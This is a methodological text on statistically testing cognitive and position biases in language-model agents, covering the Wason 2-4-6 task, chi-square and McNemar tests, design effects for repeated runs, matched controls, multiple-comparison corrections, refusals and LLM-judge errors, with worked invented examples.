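*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied evidence selection without documents, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "rising by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The rule was any three rising numbers, so triples that fitted the guess could never expose the mistake, whereas 1, 2, 10 would have exposed it because it fits the rule but not the guess.

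Wason's measure is the number of tests that contradict the person's current guess divided by the number that agree with it. People whose first announced rule was correct had a ratio of 1.79, and the others had 0.24. Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eight models and ran three of them both with and without written-out reasoning, for a total of eleven configurations. Each configuration played 80 games of up to 45 turns. The ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every configuration mostly proposed triples that agreed with its guess. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

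A low ratio doesn't always indicate bias. If the guess is "even numbers" and the true rule is "multiples of four", the triple 2, 6, 10 fits the guess but breaks the true rule, so testing it disproves the guess. Tests that fit a guess are uninformative only when the true rule is broader than the guess, which Jhaveri and colleagues say was generally the case in their puzzles. An agent that debugs software or diagnoses a fault won't know whether the true explanation is broader than its guess.

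Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts adapted from research on people. One tells the model to build a triple that is opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other tells it to look for two complementary rules at once. The researchers report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six configurations with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

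Configurations with higher ratios tended to solve more puzzles, but this doesn't show that a higher ratio causes success. When Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning, its success rate rose from 23% to 34% while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The model evidently drew better conclusions from its tests, even though the tests looked more biased.

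## Testing whether one option is chosen too often

The simplest test for option-selection bias compares how often an agent chooses each option with an expected share, which is how often it would choose that option without the suspected bias. Suppose an agent translates 100 different texts and can call any of five equivalent translation services. Software shuffles the list of services before each decision. These invented figures show how often the agent calls the service at each position.

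| Position on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 34 | 22 | 17 | 15 | 12 |
| Expected | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Whether 34 is too many depends on why the tester expected 20, and on how much the counts would vary by chance.

### Where the expected share comes from

In this example, the expected 20% comes from the shuffling, so it holds even if some services are better than others. Suppose one service is far better than the rest and the agent always calls it. The shuffle puts that service first in about a fifth of the lists, so the agent picks the first position about 20% of the time. The same is true of any agent that ignores position, whatever else it prefers.

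A count by service needs a stronger assumption, which is that the five services are interchangeable. Only then is 20% the right comparison for an agent that calls one service 34 times. Blankenstein and colleagues built their groups of tools by finding services with similar descriptions, having GPT-4 repeatedly remove any that couldn't do the same task, and inspecting the results by hand. This is good evidence that every tool in a group can do the job, but not that they all do it equally quickly or reliably. If one service is clearly better, an unbiased agent should call it every time instead of splitting its calls evenly.

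A coin flip also provides an expected share without any assumption about merit, like the 50% in the trial with 50 analysts.

When some options are right and others wrong, testers can compare the positions a model chooses with the positions of the right answers. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) did this for models choosing from long lists, some with 160 candidates. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved towards the front, while the positions of the right answers stayed stable. The shift also appeared when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were mostly responding to order, not to low numbers.

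This comparison can mislead if the right answers are unevenly placed and the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the right answer comes first in 40% of five-item lists. A perfect agent would pick the first position 40% of the time and a random guesser 20%. An agent that is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly would pick it 27.5% of the time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by moving the right answer through every position for each question, so all three agents would pick each position equally often.

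### Testing one position

If the decisions are independent and the agent picks the first position with probability 0.2 each time, the number of first-position choices follows a binomial distribution. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the usual test for a single share:

z = (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share) / n)

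With n = 100 decisions, the test statistic is (0.34 − 0.20) / √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.14/0.04 = 3.5. The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and 20% in repeated sets of 100 decisions. The observed share is therefore 3.5 standard errors above 20%, which gives a p-value of about 0.0005.

That p-value comes from approximating the binomial distribution with a bell curve. NIST suggests using this approximation only when the expected counts inside and outside the category are both at least five. They are 20 and 80 here, but the approximation is still rough for extreme results. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.001, which leads to the same conclusion.

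The test is valid only if the tester chose to test the first position before seeing the counts. Testing whichever of the five positions has the highest count makes a result like this up to five times as likely to occur by chance.

The 20% must also be a fixed standard, not an estimate. If the tester had estimated it from 100 control runs in which the agent picked the first position 20 times, both shares would be uncertain, and z would fall from 3.5 to about 2.2.

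### Testing all the positions together

The chi-square goodness-of-fit test compares all five counts with their expected values at once:

χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The differences from 20 are 14, 2, −3, −5 and −8. Their squares add up to 298, so χ² is 298/20, or 14.9. The first position contributes 9.8 of this. The test has four degrees of freedom, because four of the counts and the total of 100 determine the fifth. Penn State's *Lesson 16* gives 9.488 as the value χ² must reach for this test to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value for 14.9 is about 0.005.

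The expected counts don't have to be equal. In one Penn State example, the assumed colour mix of a manufacturer's sweets is 40% brown, 20% yellow, 20% orange, 10% green and 10% coffee. A sample of 580 sweets gives a χ² of 3.784, so the data are compatible with that mix.

Suppose that a search engine had ordered the translation services, and that the best service for a text appeared in positions one to five in 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of cases. An agent that always chose the best service would have expected counts of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The same observed counts differ little from these (χ² = 1.7, p = 0.78), so a tester who assumed an even split would have mistaken good choices for bias.

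*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tested where models put the right answer when they write multiple-choice questions. An even split is a sensible standard here because a writer can put the answer anywhere, and an uneven spread helps people who guess. On knowledge questions, all ten models had p-values below 0.001, although their χ² values ranged from 52 to 508.

Like the p-value, χ² becomes more extreme as the number of decisions grows. If the five shares stayed the same but the agent made 1,000 decisions instead of 100, χ² would be 149, even though the agent would be no more biased.

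### Measuring the size of the departure

Total variation distance describes the size of the departure directly:

distance = ½ × sum of |observed share − expected share|

For the translation agent, this is ½ × (0.14 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.08), or 0.16. Making the split even would require moving 16 of the 100 choices, 14 from the first position and two from the second.

The distance can't be negative, so random variation pushes its average above zero. An agent with no position preference, choosing independently each time, would average about 0.24 over sets of ten decisions, 0.08 over sets of 100, and 0.025 over sets of 1,000. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of decisions.

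To find the right baseline, a tester can simulate drawing 100 choices at random from the expected shares, compute the distance, and repeat this several thousand times. With five positions, the distance should exceed 0.13 in roughly 5% of the simulated sets and reach 0.16 in about 1%. The translation agent's result would therefore be unusual for an unbiased agent, though much less extreme than it would seem if compared with zero.

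A baseline also helps interpret the distances that remained after Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy, which were 0.108 by provider and 0.079 by position. With 500 independent choices per group of five tools, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.036, so the remaining distances are partly noise.

For K options and an even expected split, the largest possible distance is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.8 for five options and 0.5 for two. Blankenstein and colleagues reported distances as a percentage of this maximum when they compared lists of different lengths. The translation agent's distance is 20% of its maximum.

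The simulation should copy the real experiment, including how the software orders the list. If each text appears once with each of five rotations of the list, an agent that always calls the same service will pick every position exactly once per text, so its distance by position would be zero, not 0.08. Blankenstein and colleagues compared rotation with random shuffling in GPT-3.5 and found similar shares by provider, with no share moving by more than about ten percentage points. The two methods still have different baselines for position.

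### Repeated runs of the same task

All the p-values so far assume 100 independent decisions. But testers often run a small number of tasks several times, because good tasks take work to write. Suppose the 100 decisions come from 20 texts, and the software shuffles the list once for each text and keeps that order for five runs. If the agent prefers a particular service for legal German, it may pick that service, and therefore the same position, in all five runs of a legal text. Those five choices contain less information than five choices on different texts.

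The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the within-task correlation, which is 0 if two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 decisions give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

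Dividing χ² by the design effect reduces it from 14.9 to about 5 and raises the p-value from 0.005 to about 0.29. The expected distance for an unbiased agent rises from 0.08 to about 0.14, close to the observed 0.16. The z-score for the first position falls from 3.5 to 2.0 (p ≈ 0.04). A tester who had predicted a first-position preference would still have weak evidence for it, because the z-test is specific to that preference, while χ² covers any departure from unbiased choice.

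A p-value of 0.29 isn't evidence that the agent is unbiased. The 95% interval for the first-position share is roughly 25% to 44% with 100 independent decisions, and 20% to 51% with the equivalent of 33. The smaller sample is compatible with anything from almost no preference to a very strong one.

Lehtonen (2012) gives an extreme example in *Frekvenssiaineistojen asetelmaperusteinen analyysi*, a set of Finnish lecture notes on survey analysis. A survey of 1,000 workers in 50 workplaces finds that 84% have occupational health care, compared with a hypothesised 80%. Treating the workers as independent gives a χ² of 10.0 and a p-value of 0.0016. But the design effect is 20, the same as the number of workers per workplace, so the survey provides as much information as 50 independent observations. The corrected χ² is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.48. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the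 same principle to language models. If scores within a group of questions are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents, at least when the outcome is whether they succeed. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The within-task correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that can require several tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires finding facts in several documents. The correlation for choices could be higher or lower, so a tester should estimate it from a pilot.

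Even a modest correlation between runs of the same task matters when there are many runs per task. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models 120 questions, such as "Who's the best estate agent in this city?", five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. The correlation among the 20 answers to a question was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. The design effect can also vary widely within one study. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a coding study with 13 runs per task, it ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes.

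Repeating the same tasks soon adds little information. If the agent translated each of the 20 texts 50 times, the 1,000 decisions would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones, and more runs of the same texts could never raise that number above 40. Adding new tasks helps much more. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each then gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each.

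Shuffling the list before every run is a simpler remedy when testing for a position preference. An agent that always prefers one service will then choose a random position each time, so under the null hypothesis the positions are independent even within a task, and the original χ² test is valid again. The tester must still account for clustering when estimating how strong the position preference would be on new tasks, because position may matter for some tasks and not others.

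### What the correction leaves uncertain

Dividing by a design effect is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistical software SAS, describes in detail a common version for counts, the Rao–Scott test. The test allows each category to have its own design effect and combines them into one correction. A refinement accounts for uncertainty in the estimated correction, and with 20 texts it would raise the p-value only slightly, to about 0.30. A further refinement helps when the design effects differ considerably between categories. R Documentation's *svygofchisq* describes a function for this kind of test with any set of expected shares.

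Having few tasks is still a problem after any of these corrections. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. The 20 texts are within the 11-to-20 range. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) had a similar design, with 15 tasks run five times in each condition. It treats the task as the unit of analysis and presents its intervals as describing only those 15 tasks, which is reasonable with so few.

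Other researchers can check for dependence only if a study publishes its counts for each task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one harmful response. Because the report counts prompts rather than responses, readers can't calculate from it what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

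### How many decisions a test needs

The required sample depends on the smallest bias worth detecting. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula based on the expected share p₀ and the true share p₁. For a 0.05 significance level and 80% power, it is

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Power of 80% means that if the true share is p₁, the test will give a significant result in four out of five experiments. Distinguishing a 30% share from 20% requires [(1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.458) / 0.1]², or about 137, independent decisions. An optional correction for approximating whole-number counts with a bell curve adds ten.

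The table applies the formula to other biases, without that correction. The last column assumes five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5.

| True share, when 20% is expected | Independent decisions | Decisions with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 528 | 1,584 |
| 30% | 137 | 411 |
| 40% | 36 | 108 |

Detecting a difference from 20% that is half as large requires a sample roughly four times as large. With the 20 texts, which are equivalent to 33 independent decisions, a tester could reliably detect a first-position share only if it were at least a little over 40%. A tester could detect a 30% share by running 137 different texts once each.

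### Balanced totals that hide a bias

An even total doesn't rule out bias, because an agent may favour early positions in some tasks and late positions in others. Suppose another agent translates 50 legal texts and 50 news stories, with these counts by position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal texts | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| News stories | 0 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
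| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The totals give a χ² of 0 and a distance of 0. Tested separately, each type of text gives a χ² of 15 and a distance of 0.20. If the decisions are independent, one can add the two χ² values and their degrees of freedom, which gives a χ² of 30 on eight degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0002.

The tester should decide how to group the data in advance, because if they try enough groupings, one will show a pattern by chance. Natural groupings include task type, list length and model.

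Pooling counts from different models is particularly risky because it can hide opposite preferences. *SCOPE* (2025) found that Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often picked the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. These models are now old, but the same risk applies to any set of models. Preferences also varied with the number of options. ChatGPT models favoured the first of four options, but GPT-3.5-turbo leaned towards the end when there were five.

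*CCD-Bench* (2025) shows that a total can hide differences between answers even when most of them share the same position bias. It had 17 models choose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas, where each answer reflected a different group of cultures. It balanced the order so that each answer appeared in each position almost equally often. Without position bias, each position would therefore account for about 10% of the times an answer was chosen. The first position was overrepresented for nine of the ten answers. For example, it accounted for 15.6% of the choices of the Confucian Asian answer. The exception was the Nordic answer, which models chose slightly more often from the fourth position (12.7%) than from the first (11.4%).

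The Nordic answer was also one of the most popular, and its share varied least with position. Position may matter less when a model already has a strong preference, as in the groups of tools where one provider dominated. A position effect measured on options the model rates almost equally could therefore overstate how much position affects decisions with a clear best option.

Balancing the order of the answers spreads the advantage of the first position evenly among them, but the models can still favour that position just as strongly. It also makes the preference easier to measure. *CCD-Bench* nevertheless attributes the modest size of the position effect to its balanced order and suggests better randomisation to reduce what remains.

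## Testing whether a changed cue changes the answers

Counting an agent's choices can show bias only if we know how often an unbiased agent would make each choice, and often we don't. An agent that recommends the same laptop in 60% of runs may be biased, or the laptop may simply be good. Comparing paired runs with and without the cue avoids this problem, because preferences unrelated to the cue affect both runs in the same way.

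Suppose a research agent answers 200 questions, and the sources for each question support both a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The cue is a "verified source" label on a document that supports the wrong answer. These invented figures show how often the agent chose the wrong answer.

| | Wrong answer without the cue | Other answer without the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with the cue | 30 | 50 | 80 |
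| Other answer with the cue | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The agent chose the wrong answer in 40% of tasks with the cue and 20% without it, a difference of +20 percentage points.

In 140 tasks, the outcome was the same in both runs. The evidence about the cue comes from the other 60. If the cue made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so the expected split is 30 to 30, however often the agent normally chooses the wrong answer. McNemar's test compares this with the actual split of 50 to 10:

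χ² = (50 − 10)² / (50 + 10) = 1,600/60 ≈ 26.7

With one degree of freedom, χ² has to reach only 3.84 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value here is about 0.0000002.

The 95% interval for the difference comes from its standard error. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n is the number of tasks,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 8)/200 ≈ 0.036

so the interval is 20 ± 7 points, or about 13 to 27. If the tester had used 200 different tasks in each condition, the standard error would have been 4.5 points instead of 3.6. Matching that precision without pairing would take about half as many tasks again in each condition.

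This formula fails when few answers change, and gives an interval of zero width when none do. Xiao and Yu therefore used a method by Robert Newcombe, which gives an interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points when none of 200 answers changes.

A non-significant result doesn't establish that a cue is harmless. An equivalence test can support that claim if the tester decides in advance how small an effect counts as negligible. Xiao and Yu required the whole 90% interval to be within ±5 points. In their test of wrong suggestions from users, Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly failed, with an interval from −5.05 to +1.00. Agents that often change their answers need more tasks to pass. If 60 of 200 answers changed and split exactly 30 to 30, the 90% interval would still be about ±6.4 points. It would take about 325 tasks to get it within ±5.

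The two runs should differ only in the cue. If a tester does all the runs without the cue one week and all the runs with it the next, a model update could look like an effect of the cue, so it is safer to alternate them. Live search results can also change between runs. Xiao and Yu avoided this with a search tool that always ranks the same documents in the same order for a given query. The software around the agent and the isolated environment it runs in also need to stay fixed. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions, including how to design that software and environment.

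### Answers that change without a cue

In the example, 60 of the 200 answers (30%) changed, but some would have changed even if the cue had stayed the same, so the 30% does not measure the agent's susceptibility to the cue. An agent that picks an option at random with probability 0.3 changes its answer in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of repeat runs of the same task. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, reports that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

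The 20-point difference doesn't have this problem, because random changes go in both directions and tend to cancel out. Liu and Gao likewise note that in McNemar's test, noise makes a real effect harder to detect but can't create a systematic one.

Repeated runs of the same condition show how much change to expect from chance. Suppose the tester runs every task twice in each condition. The two runs without the cue disagree in 16% of tasks, and the two with it disagree in 20%. A run with the cue disagrees with one without it in 30%. Chance accounts for 18% on average, which leaves 12%. For yes-or-no outcomes, this remainder has an exact meaning:

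disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within conditions = average of (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the agent chooses the wrong answer on task i without and with the cue. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so the typical shift is 35 percentage points. If the cue shifted every task by 20 points, the remainder would be only 4%, so the cue must affect some tasks much more than others. The remainder can also reveal a cue that pushes the agent towards the wrong answer in some tasks and away from it in others, which McNemar's test could miss.

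*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its whole procedure by comparing two samples from repeated runs of the same model. There is no true difference between the samples, so if the test detects one, the test is faulty. The earlier method that the paper adapts also included positive controls, which are changes with a known effect that the test should detect.

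Chance can also mislead a tester who looks only at tasks the agent first got right. An agent that gives a wrong answer 30% of the time on every task will get about 30% of those tasks wrong on the next run, with or without a cue. This is called regression to the mean. Liu and Gao considered explaining their results by how often models abandoned their first verdict, but dropped the idea when prompt changes unrelated to the evidence produced similar rates. The override rate for false tool output is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts only answers that contain the specific false content, which an agent would rarely produce by chance.

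### More runs of each task

Repeated runs also make the estimate more precise. The tester calculates the rate of wrong answers for each task in each condition, subtracts one condition's rate from the other's, and averages the differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. In the example, ten runs per task in each condition would reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to 2.2. More runs could not reduce it below 2.0, because the cue's effect varies between tasks.

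Repeating the same tasks soon adds little to a test of one option's share. It helps more in a paired comparison, where much of the variation between tasks cancels out and more of the remaining noise comes from differences between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that differences between runs usually caused most of the remaining noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone or averaging over runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang expects larger gains when the two models are similar, and a test of a cue compares a model with itself.

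Testers sometimes try to remove the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against this unless the lower temperature is what the tester wants to study. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, and a cue raises the probability of the wrong one from 0.30 to 0.45. At temperature zero, the agent would choose the right answer with or without the cue, and the effect would disappear. If the cue instead raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the agent would go from always right to always wrong, which would greatly exaggerate a 10-point effect.

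### Controls that match everything but the cue

Adding a cue often means adding text, and extra text can change an agent's behaviour whatever it contains. A run without the cue is therefore not always the right comparison. A matched control adds the same amount and kind of material without the feature under test.

In one of the fictional worlds in Xiao and Yu's experiment with dead-end searches, the question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The productive trail leads through four documents to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and her organisation, Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the event's organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and Meridian Analytics, and never reaches the answer.

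Some runs began with no earlier searches. In others, the context already contained ten searches along the dead end, with their results. In the control runs, the context contained ten searches for unrelated documents from the same world, with the same number of results per search and a total length within 5% of the dead-end version. The agent could then make up to 12 calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

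Qwen3-Next changed its answer 100% of the time with no earlier searches, 87% after the neutral searches and 23.5% after the dead-end searches. The neutral history lowered the rate by 13 points (95% interval 8.6 to 18.4), which is the effect of context load, meaning a history of that length and format. The dead-end content lowered it by a further 63.5 points (55.3 to 70.1).

The other eight models in this comparison changed strategy in every run with a neutral history, so the control made no difference to their estimates. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the dead-end effect was only 3.6 points, or seven of 197 worlds. All seven changes went in the same direction, so an exact McNemar's test gives p = 2 × 0.5⁷ = 0.016.

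An agent should be more willing to try something else after ten fruitless searches, but the wording of the prompt may explain why Qwen3-Next wasn't. The inserted dead-end history ended with a request to "Continue your investigation from where you left off", which an agent could interpret as an instruction to keep pursuing the same lead. The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because its neutral searches moved between unrelated people and companies and left no lead to pursue. Repeating the experiment with a different closing request would test the explanation.

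Qwen3-Next changed strategy 8 percentage points less often when the prompt described the earlier searches as another assistant's work. The 95% interval, −15.6 to −0.3, excludes zero, but the exact test gave p = 0.056. The two methods can disagree near the significance threshold. Xiao and Yu had decided beforehand to count a difference as an effect only if it was significant by both methods, so they did not count this one.

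In a further version, they rigged the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, without inserting anything. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs. It changed strategy in 24 of those, which is 96% of the runs that got that far but 12% of all runs. The 25 runs may have been unusual from the start, since the agent usually stopped before a sixth search. A tester who compares only runs that reach a later step has the same problem, because the cue may affect which runs reach it, so it is safer to include every run.

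The anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues has no matched control. Only the treatment version includes a question about a number before the main question, so a changed answer could come from the number or from having an extra question. A third version with the same extra question but a low number would separate the two effects.

### Testing many models and biases

A tester who checks ten models for five biases runs 50 tests. If no model has any of the biases, testing at the 5% significance level still produces 2.5 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

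Two common corrections begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and counts only the earlier ones as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the p-value in position k with 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

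With five invented p-values, the limits are as follows.

| p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four of these are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a report that makes a separate claim about each model, where any false claim would matter. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many biases, where the tester will recheck the promising ones.

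The tester also has to decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. Xiao and Yu applied Holm's method separately to each outcome, so their ten tests of document order formed one group. Comparing models adds more tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 questions, which gives 15 pairs. He concludes that claims about which model ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis uses pairing and corrects for multiple comparisons.

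Corrections limit false alarms, but they don't fix the exaggerated size of an effect that a tester picked because it was large. For example, Liu and Gao's instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify produced an 18-point gain on the 83 functions they used to choose it, with a p-value of 0.001 even after Holm's correction. On 66 new functions, the gain was 8 points and no longer significant, as the instruction corrected ten verdicts but made five correct ones wrong. Assurances also misled the models less on the new functions, so there was less to gain. Liu and Gao responded by developing later remedies on one set of functions and testing the chosen remedy once on another, which is a good habit for anyone who can easily try many prompts.

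### Tasks that share a template

Testers often create hundreds of tasks by filling in a few templates. If the 200 tasks in the example came from 20 templates with ten versions each, the cue might have a strong effect in some templates and almost none in others. Pairing removes differences in how hard the templates are, but not differences in the cue's effect.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each template before squaring them. If the cue's effects on tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises from 3.6 to about 6 points, and the interval widens from 13–27 to roughly 8–32. *A Calibrated Instrument* handles paraphrases of a question similarly, by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from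 typical LLM evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Mixed-effects logistic regression is an alternative that models the groups explicitly:

log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b × cue + template effect + task effect

The cue variable is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. The template and task effects account for differences in difficulty, and b measures the effect of the cue. An extra term can let that effect vary between templates. The model can handle several runs per task, and even missing runs, as long as the reason they are missing is unrelated to what their answers would have been.

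In the 200-task example, the odds of a wrong answer rise from 0.25 to 0.67 overall, a ratio of 2.7. Within tasks, the estimated odds ratio is 50/10, or 5. The first ratio describes the whole set and the second describes a single task, so both are correct. A mixed-effects model estimates something closer to the second, which makes the effect sound larger. Converting the result back to percentage points avoids confusion.

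*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, presents this family of models as an option for AI evaluation. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that such models need more assumptions than simple averages but can give narrower intervals. It also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to the effect of a cue. If the tester cares only about these 200 tasks, the only uncertainty is variation between runs, and the standard error in the example is 3.0 points. For a claim about similar tasks, the standard error is the full 3.6 points, or 6 if the tasks share templates.

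Official advice on these choices is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a separate draft guide until 31 March 2026.

A study that uses only one wording can't show whether its result depends on that wording, however the data are analyzed. Malberg and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of each bias, all from the same pair of templates. Their scenarios varied the industry and the decision, but not the wording of the test. Liu and Gao also used one wording per condition. A better design uses several independently written versions, changes only the cue within each pair, and reports the effect for each version. An average effect of 20 points could come from two versions with an effect of 35 and three with an effect of 10, in which case the wording deserves as much attention as the cue.

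### Missing runs and refusals

Some runs produce no usable answer because of an error, an empty response or a safety filter. Dropping those tasks is harmless if the failures are random, but the failures may be related to the cue. In Xiao and Yu's test of document order with Claude Fable 5, 40 of the 200 runs with the wrong document first returned nothing, as did 34 of the 200 with the right document first. The 135 complete pairs gave an effect of 9.6 points.

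Counting all the missing answers against the effect, and then all in its favour, gives the range of −8.5 to +28.5 points. The width depends only on how many answers are missing, and 74 out of 200 gives 37 points. The range accounts for missing answers but not for chance, so it isn't a confidence interval. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with three missing answers, the range was 20.0 to 21.5. When Xiao and Yu tested wrong suggestions, Fable returned 63 empty responses without the suggestion and 31 with it, and they excluded the model from that comparison.

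A refusal to choose is different, because the agent did respond. The tester should count it as a separate outcome and check whether the cue affects it, since becoming more cautious is a different fault, if it is a fault at all, from adopting the user's mistake. In Haiku, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Nearly 11 of those points came from extra wrong answers, and the rest came from extra refusals to choose.

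Counting refusals as errors can also exaggerate an effect. Liu and Gao found that false assurances made deepseek-chat miss ten vulnerable functions it had caught when given true notes. The model wrongly called eight of them safe and gave no verdict on the other two.

### Mistakes by an LLM judge

Researchers often have another LLM grade the answers, and that judge makes mistakes. If it makes them equally often in both conditions, they shrink the measured effect:

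measured difference = (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate) × true difference

The false-positive rate is the share of other answers that the judge mistakes for the wrong answer, and the miss rate is the share of wrong answers it overlooks. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 17.

Mistakes that depend on the cue are worse because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the label makes the agent discuss the wrong answer more often without choosing it more often, and the judge sometimes confuses discussing an answer with choosing it. If the agent chooses the wrong answer 20% of the time in both conditions, and the judge catches all of those cases but has a false-positive rate of 10% with the cue and 2% without it, the measured difference will be 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 percentage points.

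Xiao and Yu chose judges from different model families than the agents being graded, and had a second judge settle refusals and disputed cases. They also tested seven judges on 330 answers with known grades. Six made no mistakes, and the seventh was right at least 96.7% of the time. A simple text matcher, which had no way to record a refusal, was right only 63.3% of the time. A later audit found that the judges had seen only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. Regrading the 342 affected records in the main dataset changed 35 grades.

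Test answers with known grades may be easier than real ones, so a tester should also have people grade a sample from each condition without telling them which condition each answer came from. The sample should be reasonably large. In Liu and Gao's study, one author's labels for 20 answers agreed completely with those of two LLM annotators, but 20 agreements in a row are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit.

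### Floors, ceilings and memorised answers

A cue can't do much to raise a rate that is already close to 100% or lower one that is close to zero, so a model that flags nearly every function can look resistant to a cue that causes false alarms. A pilot can help the tester choose tasks where the rate without the cue is in the middle.

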